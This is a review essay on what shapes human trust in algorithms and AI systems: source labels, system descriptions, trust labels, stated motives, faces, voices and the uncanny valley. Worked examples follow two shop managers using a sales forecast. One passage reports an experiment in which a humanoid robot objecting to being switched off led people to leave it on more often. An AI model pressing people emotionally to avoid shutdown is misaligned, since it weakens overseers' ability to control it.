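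These figures measure trust at the first output, but Logg and colleagues also measured it earlier in two experiments. In the student sample, another 52 participants chose an adviser before seeing any advice, and 39 chose the algorithm over another participant. The other experiment had 403 participants, and the task was to rank an American state by its number of airline passengers. Before anyone made an estimate, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88 per cent chose the algorithm.

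This second choice comes very close to a pure measure of initial trust, with up to a dollar at stake. However, besides the label, participants read that experienced transportation analysts had developed the algorithm and that it was "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts". They read no such praise of the other participant, so some of the 88 per cent may have been responding to the praise.

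Other participants in the same experiment chose between the algorithm and their own estimate, and 66 per cent chose the algorithm. This was lower than the 88 per cent who chose it over a stranger's estimate, because participants thought more highly of their own estimates than of a stranger's. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups. People typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards anyone's advice, so a manager who sticks to her own figure over a program's may distrust programs, or she may treat the regional buyer's advice the same way. Studies in which people override a machine can therefore show distrust of machines only if they also measure how people respond to another adviser.

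But participants had little reason to trust the human advice in these experiments. They knew only that it came from people who had taken part in a study, and most managers would presumably give more weight to a buyer with 20 years' experience in dairy. Averaging the estimates of 275 people usually gives a much better answer than asking one of them, but participants may not have known this. Even when the human is a non-expert, people do not usually prefer the machine so clearly. Zehnle and colleagues found no difference on average in that comparison.

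The tasks may also have favoured the algorithm, because all of them asked for a number. Logg and colleagues tried to address this by including romantic attraction, which few people would consider a job for a computer. But participants still had to forecast a rating from 1 to 100, and it is easier to trust an algorithm to calculate a rating than to give advice about a marriage. Logg and colleagues also cite an older experiment by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga that did not use numerical advice. Participants working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when the same argument came from a human. This extends the effect beyond estimates, although people also expect computers to be good at logic.

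Logg and colleagues then compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in American national security, who made forecasts for their work more often. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30 per cent typical in such research. The public was more accurate than the professionals when the advice came from an algorithm, and about as accurate when it came from people.

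The professionals also discounted advice from people, so this isn't evidence that they distrusted algorithms in particular. It does suggest that the label's favourable effect depends on a person's willingness to take advice at all. The comparison can't show that expertise was the cause, because the groups differed in other ways too. For example, all but three of the professionals were men.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still trust it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm's advice was based on the estimates of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved halfway towards the person's estimate (a weight of 0.5) and adopted the algorithm's outright (a weight of 1). They gave the person a weight of 0.24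 and the algorithm 0.34, so they underweighted the algorithm by more, even though they preferred it.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

Many people seem to go further than the machine heuristic and assume that automation makes almost no mistakes. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this assumption the perfect automation schema. Someone who holds it starts with very high trust in a system because they have not yet seen it fail, but they can lose that trust quickly because a single mistake contradicts what they believed. Most people expect a colleague to make mistakes and can put one down to bad luck, but someone who expects a machine to make none sees a mistake as a sign that it is broken.

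A calculation shows how this can happen without any prejudice against machines. Suppose Owen is 95 per cent sure that the program works, which to him means a good forecast in 99 weeks out of 100. If it doesn't work, he expects a good forecast only half the time. He is equally sure that the regional buyer is competent, but he thinks that a competent buyer makes a good forecast in 80 weeks out of 100 and an incompetent one in 50. Overall, he therefore expects a good forecast about 97 per cent of the time from the program and 79 per cent of the time from the buyer. Then both get a week wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, his beliefs become:

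probability that the program works = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.28

probability that the buyer is competent = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.88

Owen now expects a good forecast from the program only 63 per cent of the time, but still expects one from the buyer 77 per cent of the time. One bad week reversed his preference, and he reasoned correctly from what he believed. If the program is right eight weeks in ten, he trusted it too much before and now trusts it too little.

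In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even over a human forecaster who did worse. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. The finding therefore concerns trust after a mistake and is compatible with high initial trust, although other researchers often cite it as evidence that people generally dislike algorithms. People also don't always lose trust after seeing mistakes. In a later experiment by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues also cite, people continued to prefer an expert system's advice after they had seen it make mistakes.

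### Automation bias

People sometimes fail to lose trust when they should. Automation bias means following an automated aid despite evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Ruth would show the first kind if she ordered 160 crates despite a sign outside saying that the road to the shop would be closed all week. She would show the second if the program didn't warn her of a bank holiday and she forgot to check the calendar. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* similarly relied on a faulty system.

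In such cases, people may defer to the aid for reasons other than its being a machine. People who use an aid at work have usually seen it get things right many times, and they may have stopped checking it for that reason. They are often busy with something else. Accepting the aid's figure may take one click, while overriding it may mean writing an explanation to head office. Ruth, with the figure already filled in and the lorry about to leave, might send the order just as readily if the form said the regional buyer had supplied the figure. Professionals who check an AI system's work all day may have all of these reasons to let an error through.

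Automation bias is evidence that people over-rely on automated systems, but not that the label causes them to. To show that the label is the cause, researchers would need a second group who received the same output, with the same track record, but believed it came from a person.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment that partly supports this view. Participants received advice either from a large language model or from a human who tried to persuade them. They rated the language model as more persuasive and more reliable, and a record of helpful advice made the language model more persuasive but not the humans. However, participants' beliefs about whether their adviser was an AI made little difference to how often they were persuaded. Among those with a human adviser, the 53 per cent who believed it was an AI were persuaded about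 as often as those who believed it was a person. Nearly everyone who had the language model recognised it. The nine people who thought it was human were, if anything, persuaded more often than the others, but nine are too few to support a conclusion.

Participants formed these beliefs themselves and reported them at the end, so this is weaker evidence than a randomly assigned label would provide. It still suggests that the language model's advantage came more from its arguments and record than from being an AI.

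### Repeating the design with language models

Logg and colleagues ran their experiments before most people had used a chatbot. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, used a similar design with 87 students at the University of Osaka. The students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated how much of each was written by a human rather than by GPT-2, an older language model. They then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student and could revise their own. They gave ChatGPT's advice more weight. Both sources were about equally accurate (0.721 and 0.719 on a scale from 0 to 1), so quality alone probably doesn't explain the preference. But unlike in the original experiments, the advice from the two sources was not identical. The ChatGPT label may also have raised trust more than it usually would, because it is natural to expect an AI to be good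 at recognising AI-generated text.

In additional sessions, Fu and Hanaki replaced the students with linguists, and participants relied more on the linguists than on other students. They relied on the linguists less than participants had relied on ChatGPT in the main experiment, but more than participants relied on ChatGPT when the researchers reran that condition. Fu and Hanaki think beliefs about AI detection had changed between the two runs. The earlier findings they review are also mixed. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people were more likely to act on advice labeled as coming from AI than on identical advice labeled as coming from peers. Zheng and colleagues, in a 2025 study of numerical estimates, found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on peers.

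The result can even depend on how researchers calculate reliance. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 students forecast figures for a fictional city, such as the number of applications for a grant. The advice supposedly came from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert:

| Source | Weight from all rounds pooled | Average of individual weights |
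|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's system ranks first under one method and last under the other. Pooling gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the student's own forecast, while averaging individual weights does not. The margins of error in the pooled figures overlap widely. Every student also saw the sources in the same order and with different tasks, so neither column isolates the effect of the label. The table is still a reason to be cautious about any claim that rests on a single measure of reliance.

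The preference for algorithms often disappears when the advice consists of words. In *Me vs. the machine?*, all participants read advice written by ChatGPT, but half believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and were less inclined to recommend following it. The supposed human adviser was a stranger, as in the experiments of Logg and colleagues. Since the label had the opposite effect here, making the human adviser anonymous is not enough to make people prefer an algorithm.

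The AI label also reduces trust when the alternative is a human expert. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two studies, with 2,280 participants in total, that presented identical medical advice as coming from an AI, a physician, or a physician working with an AI. Participants considered the advice less reliable and less empathetic when told AI was involved, even alongside a physician. By contrast, Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no systematic preference for the human answers.

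People can also rate a language model as more trustworthy for reasons unrelated to its label. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding what to give. They judged the chatbots more rational and trustworthy, but the chatbots also shared more facts and gave more reasons for their recommendations. Donations did not differ between the groups, or from those of people who received no advice.

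*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) varies the label on financial advice independently of its style. In an exploratory analysis of 1,140 ratings by 285 people, style mattered relatively more for readers' opinion of the message, and the label for how much they thought the source knew. This would explain why the same label can raise trust in a forecast and lower it in other advice. Ruth may well think that an algorithm knows more than a stranger about next week's milk sales but less than her doctor about her back.

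## The view that the description of the system matters most

The AI label lowered trust in some of these experiments and raised it in others. One possible reason is that the labels differed. Logg and colleagues attributed their advice to "an algorithm", Fu and Hanaki attributed theirs to ChatGPT, and customers in the sales experiment learned that they were talking to a chatbot. Some researchers therefore think that "AI or human" is too coarse a distinction, and that people respond to the particular words used to introduce a system. These might include its name or maker, a promise that it is trustworthy, a description of it as an expert, or a claim about its motives. If these researchers are right, the supplier could change how much Ruth and Owen trust the forecasting program by rewriting one line of the note.

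### Different names for the same system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. They point out that in many experiments, participants learn almost nothing about the system except the term for it. They chose ten terms that researchers had used for programs that make or support decisions: "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" and "technical system".

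In their first study, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each saw one of the ten terms with no explanation. They rated how clearly they could picture the thing, how complex, controllable, familiar and capable it was, and whether it had human qualities such as intentions. All six ratings varied with the term. The term accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in familiarity, but only 18 per cent in capability and 11 per cent in complexity. "Artificial intelligence" got the highest rating for human qualities, but it scored only 2.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, so people still tended to disagree that AI has a mind of its own.

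The same participants also said whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to their answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that once people compare a machine with a human, they may think of every machine as "not a human". If so, experiments that ask people to judge an AI against a person will tend to hide the effect of the term.

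The second study measured trust. Its 622 participants each read about one of two situations, which came from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, a system assigns a factory worker called Chris to check a machine component, using data on past breakdowns. In the other, it evaluates Chris's work in a call centre by analysing the content and tone of his calls. The text was the same for everyone who read about a given task, except that it attributed the decision to one of six of the terms or to "a manager". Nobody used a system, so the answers reflect initial trust. These are the average ratings for trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, next to the ratings for capability and human qualities from the first study, on a scale from 1 to 5:

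| Term | Capability | Human qualities | Trust in evaluating Chris | Trust in assigning his work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | – | – | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |

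When the task was to evaluate Chris, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence", a large difference (Cohen's d of almost 1). They also trusted an "algorithm" and a "robot" significantly more than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe these as overall differences, but their analysis used the evaluation task as its baseline, so the figures apply only to that task. When the task was to assign work, people trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least, and the differences between terms were smaller.

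The terms that sounded most capable did not always produce the most trust. In the table, terms rated more capable tend to have higher trust for assigning work (a correlation of about 0.86) but lower trust for evaluating Chris (about −0.87). Perhaps people are glad to have a powerful machine schedule maintenance but uneasy about one that judges a colleague. Six terms are too few to establish this, and different people rated capability and trust.

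The table also shows the limits of this view. When the task was to evaluate Chris, no name raised trust in the machine to the manager's level. The task also mattered more than the name, at least in this study. Changing the task from evaluation to assignment raised trust in "artificial intelligence" by 2.46 points, about twice the largest effect of changing the name.

The word "robot" alone probably doesn't explain the poor average for robots in the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues. When Langer and colleagues changed only the name, participants trusted a "robot" at least as much as "artificial intelligence" in both tasks. Ruth and Owen's task, forecasting milk sales, seems closer to assigning maintenance work than to evaluating an employee. For assigning maintenance work, "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" differed by only 0.21 points, well within the margin of error. Langer and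 colleagues did not test "AI agent", which may suggest more independence than "artificial intelligence" does.

The term also affected how fair participants thought the decision was to Chris. For evaluation, they rated the decision fairer when the system was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". The term had no significant effect on procedural justice, which the researchers measured with seven questions, such as whether Chris could appeal. Langer and colleagues suggest that effects on individual questions may have cancelled out in the average. A simpler explanation is that the questions were about the procedure, which was the same under every name.

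Langer and colleagues also conclude that a researcher's choice of term could determine whether a replication appears to succeed. Lee had found that people trusted an algorithm less than a manager to evaluate work, but about equally to assign it. The new study reproduced the first result with every term, but the second only with "computer program" and "robot". With the other four terms, participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager to assign work. But Lee had used the term "algorithm", and the second result did not reappear with that term, so something besides terminology must also have differed between the studies, even if it was only chance variation in the samples.

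Ratings don't show whether a name changes what people do, so Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, also measured how far people followed advice. In their first study, 115 participants said whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under various names, for an objective task (predicting stock prices) and a subjective one (judging romantic attraction). In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 568 participants to one name and one task, and calculated how much weight they gave the advice. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and were more likely to follow its advice on both tasks.

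This may help explain why experiments with language models have not always reproduced the preference that Logg and colleagues found. Their participants might have given the advice less weight if they had read that it came from a chatbot. But "algorithm" and "chatbot" don't mean exactly the same thing. A chatbot is a program for holding conversations, and someone who wants a stock price may reasonably prefer a program that does calculations. The name would then affect people's trust partly because they infer from it what the system is for.

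The two sets of results differ on whether the task matters. Chacon and colleagues found the same preference in both tasks, but Langer and colleagues found that the order of the terms changed between tasks. This may be because Chacon's participants could ignore the advice they received, whereas Chris had to accept the system's decision.

### Who made it, and how

Descriptions often give more information than a name. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) tested whether technical details and the identity of the developer affect how people respond to a system's output. Their 42 participants were students at an American university, recruited from computer science courses. Each did a practice job interview by video. Some days later they read six of their own answers and rated them from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for anxiety.

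They then read about the AI model that had supposedly analysed the interview. Half of them read that a graduate student had built it with a decision tree, a fairly simple technique, and trained it on 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta AI had built it as a deep neural network, trained it on 63 million news articles and adjusted it using more than 100 interview transcripts. The descriptions also gave the model's complexity as "Basic" or "Advanced". Participants had to answer a quiz on these details correctly before they could continue. In fact there was no model, and trained researchers had scored the interviews by hand, in the same way for both groups.

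Participants next saw the supposed model's ratings of 12 of their answers, including the six they had already rated, and rated all 12 themselves. Those who had read the advanced description moved their earlier ratings further towards the system's, and their ratings across all 12 answers were closer to it. They also agreed more with the system's written feedback and were more willing to apply it in future interviews, but they did not report significantly more trust in the system.

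The description may still have affected trust. With 21 people in each group, the experiment had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and trust ratings did tend to be higher with the advanced description. Participants rated their trust at the end, after seeing 12 sets of output. By then, the system's feedback, which was equally good in both groups, may have mattered more than the description.

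The experiment can't show which part of the description made the difference, because the developer, the technique, the training data and the word "Advanced" all changed together. Participants may have been impressed by Meta, by the 63 million articles or simply by being told that the model was complex. Computer science students also had some reason to expect more of a large neural network, because it usually handles language better than a decision tree. Ruth would learn very little from the same description, and she might take it as a sign of quality only because it sounds difficult.

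A famous company's name is not always an advantage. A survey by Gillespie and colleagues, cited in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), found that people trusted AI from universities and research institutions more than AI from private companies. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, however, the university's model did worse. The technical details may have affected participants more than the maker did, or participants may have seen a graduate student as a beginner rather than a representative of a university. To isolate the effect of the maker, researchers would have to show everyone identical answers from one language model and change only the company's name. They could test the effect of the company's country in the same way, for instance by telling some participants that it was American and others that it was Chinese.

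### Assurances and labels

A supplier can also tell people that its system deserves trust. Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because they think trust makes sense only towards someone who can care about others, and they prefer to call machines "reliable". *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) compared the two labels by having 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three situations involving AI that assists drivers.

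The choice of word made almost no difference to these judgements. On a five-point scale, the two groups differed by at most 0.08 points in how far they held the AI accountable, how much they blamed it, and how confident they felt about driving with it or learning to use it. The word also did not change their overall acceptance of the technology. But readers of the "trustworthy" text agreed more that such systems care about people's well-being and that learning to use them would be easy.

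Neither of these exceptions is strong evidence that the word "trustworthy" makes people see a machine as kinder. The text had explained that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", as Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge, so participants may only have been repeating what they had read. The result for ease of learning barely reached significance (p = 0.048). Since the researchers analysed eight such statements separately, there was about a one in three chance of at least one such result even if the word had no effect. The experiment also had no group that read neither text, so although it shows that "trustworthy" has little advantage over "reliable", both words might raise trust compared with saying nothing.

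Graded labels have much clearer effects. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one indicating low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Higher ratings increased trust and reduced anxiety. Text labels produced more trust than traffic-light labels, but people would pay a larger premium for a better rating when it was shown as a traffic light.

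In the 2026 experiment, Pfeuffer used the traffic light to show how far a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. The 100 participants, who lived in Germany or Austria, saw pictures of products with invented brands. A greener light again raised trust, along with acceptance, willingness to use the product and the price people would pay. The label did not affect their opinion of the brand. Half of the products also had an advertising slogan, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." The slogans did not affect trust, even on products without a label, so people don't respond to every favourable description.

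The large effect of the traffic light is not very surprising. Participants had just learned that green meant high trustworthiness and red meant low, and they knew hardly anything else about each product when they said how far they trusted it. They also saw all the colours in turn, which drew attention to the difference. Anyone who understood the label and took it at face value would have answered as they did. The experiment shows that people can read such a label and are willing to believe it, but not how much weight they would give it in a shop, where they would also consider the price and a friend's opinion.

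In both experiments, people trusted unlabelled products about as much as products with an intermediate label. Pfeuffer considers this a bias, because nothing justified an intermediate rating. But if people know nothing about a product and think good and bad ones are about equally common, an intermediate rating is a sensible guess. That guess becomes a mistake once labels are common and makers can choose whether to display them, since a maker with a red rating would prefer to show no label.

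Much of the research on AI labels, including work by Scharowski and by Wischnewski, concerns certification labels, which a product either has or lacks. Pfeuffer argues that when certification is voluntary, a product without the label may have failed the assessment or may never have been assessed, and buyers who assume the second will trust some bad products too much. A graded label avoids this problem for products that carry it, but it would have to be compulsory, as Pfeuffer recommends, to avoid the problem for all products.

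### Whether a label from a real audit is still a surface cue

A surface identity cue doesn't show how well a system performs, so a label that reports the result of a proper test seems to be something else. Suppose half of all sales-forecasting programs are good. An auditor tests each one against past sales and gives a seal to 90 per cent of the good programs and, by mistake, to 10 per cent of the bad ones. If Ruth's program has the seal, then by Bayes' rule:

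probability that the program is good = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Suppose instead that suppliers may award themselves the seal, and that 90 per cent do, whether their program is good or bad. The probability that the program is good then stays at 0.5, as it was before Ruth saw the seal. The two seals may look identical, but only the first is evidence of performance. If Ruth trusts both equally, her calibration improves on average with the first seal and worsens with the second.

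Whether a label is a surface cue therefore depends on how the product got it, which the buyer usually can't see. Some people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, had mixed feelings about letting developers certify themselves, and one wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Another distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance.

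The seal's value as evidence also depends on what the auditor measured. A genuine audit of data security is evidence about data security, but not about whether the shop will sell 160 crates. If the seal makes Ruth more confident in the forecast, it works as a surface cue for the forecast even though it is accurate. Detailed labels can reduce this confusion by listing what the auditor tested, but some of the interviewees worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

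Pfeuffer assigned the traffic-light colours at random to products that did not exist. Pfeuffer gave no thresholds for the colours, partly because Pfeuffer thinks objective criteria for such a rating do not yet exist. This is a good way to measure how people respond to a label, and it shows that a label can raise trust without any information behind it, at least when an experimenter vouches for it. An experiment on calibration would need real systems of known quality, some labelled accurately and some misleadingly.

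### What the system supposedly wants

People can also hear about a system's motives. In an experiment by Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, 310 participants talked to a chatbot that offered mental health support, to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told one group that it cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules for turning a user's words into a reply. Afterwards they rated statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

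| Chatbot and stated motive | Trustworthy | Empathetic | Gave effective advice | Would recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, caring | 5.13 | 5.24 | 4.52 | 4.83 |
| GPT-3, no motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 3.65 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3, manipulative | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| ELIZA, caring | 1.83 | 1.96 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| ELIZA, no motives | 1.88 | 1.49 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| ELIZA, manipulative | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.09 | 1.23 |

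With GPT-3, participants who were told the chatbot was caring rated it 1.32 points more trustworthy than those who were told it was manipulative, a Cohen's d of about 0.8. This is a large effect for a single statement, especially since participants rated the chatbot after talking to it and could have relied on the conversation instead. The warning about manipulation lowered ratings of trustworthiness, but people who read it were about as willing to recommend the chatbot as those who read that it had no motives.

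With ELIZA, the description made no significant difference to any of these ratings. Participants strongly agreed that ELIZA was repetitive and often made no sense, and describing its motives could not make up for that. A description seems to influence users only if the system behaves more or less as described. GPT-3 could write a sympathetic reply, which users might interpret as care or manipulation, depending on what they expected.

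Participants were less likely to believe a negative description of the chatbot than a positive or neutral one. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79 per cent of those told it had no motives, but only 44 per cent of those told it was manipulative. Liu suggests that negative descriptions work differently because telling people to be suspicious encourages them to form their own opinions. A warning that a chatbot flatters its users might have the same effect.

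These percentages probably differed between the two chatbots. ELIZA users who thought it had caring motives gave it an average of 3.40 for empathy, while those who had merely read that it was caring gave it 1.96. A gap this large would be surprising if nearly nine in ten of those who read the description had believed it.

MIT News also describes a feedback loop in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly and its replies became warmer in turn, while the opposite happened when people thought it was manipulative. If so, the description changes how the system behaves as well as how people see it. The statistics from Pataranutaporn and colleagues support the negative half of this loop better than the positive half. They scored the emotional tone of each message using two methods. When users thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both sides of the conversation became more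 negative by both methods. When users thought it was caring, GPT-3's replies became significantly more positive by only one method, and the users' messages did not become significantly more positive by either.

This analysis also grouped people by the motive they perceived, not by the description they were randomly assigned. Some may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation was going badly. To test whether the description itself starts the loop, the researchers would need to compare the tone of conversations across the randomly assigned groups. In any case, the loop requires a system that responds to how people talk to it, and Owen's program would forecast 160 crates whatever he thought of its motives.

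## The view that appearance matters most

A supplier can also change what managers see without changing the program. For example, it could send the milk forecasts to a stockroom tablet that shows a face and reads "160 crates" aloud. Some researchers think this would affect Ruth's trust more than any wording in the note, because people judge machines with the habits they use on strangers. Most train passengers have some opinion of the person opposite before either of them speaks. If the face sets off the same habit, Ruth will begin to trust or distrust it before she reads what it is called.

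This view holds that people respond to machines socially, and that appearance drives this response more than words do. The evidence is much stronger for the social response than for the importance of appearance.

### Computers as social actors

The idea that people treat computers as social actors dates from the early 1990s. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) summarises the research behind it, which found that people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and preferred working with computers they saw as teammates. In one experiment, Nass and colleagues described a television set as a specialist if it showed only news or only entertainment, and as a generalist if it showed both. Participants liked the specialist more and thought it more informative. Reeves and Nass explained such results by arguing that the human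 brain never evolved a separate way of responding to simulated people, so it responds to them as if they were real.

But the television set had no face, and participants responded to a description. That result fits the view that descriptions matter most at least as well as the view that appearance does. To support the claim about appearance, researchers also have to show that some cues trigger social responses more strongly than others. Lombard and Xu have proposed such a ranking, in which a human shape or a human voice is enough by itself to make people respond socially, while text or machine-sounding speech is not.

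Responding socially to a machine also differs from trusting it. In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, participants left a small humanoid robot called NAO on more often when it objected to being switched off. They may have felt sorry for it or been surprised, but neither reaction would be a reason to trust it with an everyday task.

### What people infer from a machine's face

*The Face of Trust* (Song and Luximon, 2021) reviews research which found that people form an impression of a stranger's face within about a tenth of a second. This impression is mainly a judgement of how trustworthy and how dominant the person looks. People also see faces in objects such as the front of a car, so a robot's face could plausibly prompt the same judgements.

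Song and Luximon tested whether the proportions of a robot's face affect how much people trust it. People whose faces are wide for their height tend to strike others as more dominant and less trustworthy, but Song and Luximon predicted that people would trust a wide-faced robot more. They reasoned that dominance may be unpleasant in a stranger but attractive in a possession, because it makes the owner feel more powerful.

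In an online experiment, 240 people each saw one of six drawings of a robot. The face was round or rectangular, and its ratio of width to height was 2:3, 1:1 or 3:2. Participants then rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a nine-point scale. Ability corresponds roughly to what psychologists call competence, and the other two are closer to warmth. Narrow faces scored about 5.4 on average, faces as wide as they were tall 6.0, and wide faces 6.2. The gap between wide and narrow faces is about half a standard deviation. Whether the face was round or rectangular made no significant difference.

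Participants never saw the robot do anything, so these ratings measure initial trust. They show that a drawing alone can shift that trust, and that designers can't simply copy the rules for human faces. The reason for the ratings is unclear. The wide faces did not score significantly higher than the equal-sided ones, so participants may have disliked the narrow face rather than been drawn to a dominant one. A head 1.5 times as tall as it is wide may have looked odd on that body. Participants also tended to agree that the narrowest face was wide (6.15 out of 9), which suggests that they weren't judging it by the standards they use for people.

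### Voice and gender

A talking tablet has both a face and a voice. In *Understanding Linguistic and Visual Factors that Affect Human Trust Perception*, Tyulina, Emmanouil and Levitan (2024) compared how the two affect trust by asking 150 people to rate photographs paired with short recordings. The researchers chose photographs and recordings that earlier raters had found especially trustworthy or untrustworthy, then shuffled the pairs. The face accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, the voice for 4 per cent and the person's sex for 2 per cent. Participants trusted women more than men, and the gap was wider when the photograph looked untrustworthy. They also tended to give lower ratings when the speaker hesitated or used many filler words.

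Although the study is about virtual agents, all the faces and voices belonged to real people, and the questionnaire asked how trustworthy each "individual" was. The results therefore describe how people judge other people, and they may not judge machines the same way. The comparison between face and voice is also uncertain, because fifteen raters had scored each photograph but only three had labelled each recording. The photographs may have differed more in how trustworthy they looked than the recordings did in how trustworthy they sounded.

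The experiments on artificial voices that Xu and colleagues collected suggest that the manner of a voice can matter more than whether a human produced it. In the largest, with 640 participants, a virtual assistant with a human voice seemed only slightly more trustworthy than one with a synthetic voice (a Cohen's d of about 0.14). In a British experiment with 110 participants, a computer agent whose voice sounded as if it were smiling seemed much more trustworthy than one with a neutral voice (a d of about 0.85). Torre and colleagues also found that people thought a robot with a standard British accent was more credible than robots with regional accents, although accent is a surface cue that doesn't indicate how well a robot works.

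A mismatch between face and voice can also reduce trust. Gong and Nass found that people were less willing to disclose private information to a computer agent when it combined a humanlike face with a machine's voice, or the reverse. People might therefore trust a cartoon face less with a newsreader's voice than with an obviously synthetic one.

### The uncanny valley

In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that designers could not win people's trust just by making machines look as human as possible. He thought people would like robots more as they became more human, up to a point, and then suddenly find them eerie when they looked almost human. Robots would become likable again only when people could no longer tell them from humans. Researchers call this drop the uncanny valley, after the dip it forms on a graph of liking against human-likeness.

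Mori based his graph on his own impressions, and later tests often used only a few robots or digital blends of human and robot faces, which can look strange for other reasons. Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?* explains how Mathur and Reichling (2016) sought a fairer sample. They searched Google Images for robots and took the first 80 clear pictures of androids that engineers had built to interact with people, leaving out toys and copies of famous people. One group of online participants rated how mechanical or human each face looked. A separate group of 342 rated how friendly and enjoyable, rather than creepy, dealing with each robot might be. As the faces became more human, liking rose at first, then fell well below neutral, and recovered for the most human faces. The curve was nearly the same for faces that showed little emotion.

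In a larger follow-up, Mathur, Reichling and colleagues (2020), in *Uncanny but not confusing*, used 182 faces with neutral expressions, of which 122 belonged to robots and 60 to people. At six universities in four countries, 358 participants rated every face for human-likeness and, about two weeks later, for likability. Both scales ran from −100 to 100. These are the turning points of the curve that best fitted the ratings:

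| Point on the curve | Human-likeness | Likability |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | −80.9 | −18.0 |
| Bottom of the valley | −23.6 | −67.4 |
| Final peak | 93.2 | 59.6 |

The valley is deep, but its lowest point lies only 38 per cent of the way from "extremely mechanical" to "extremely human-like", which is not where Mori put it. Participants almost always recognised the faces there as robots. The first peak is also below zero, so people tended to find plainly mechanical faces at least slightly unpleasant, although they rated a few positively. The final peak is weak evidence about robots, because many of the faces at that end of the scale were human.

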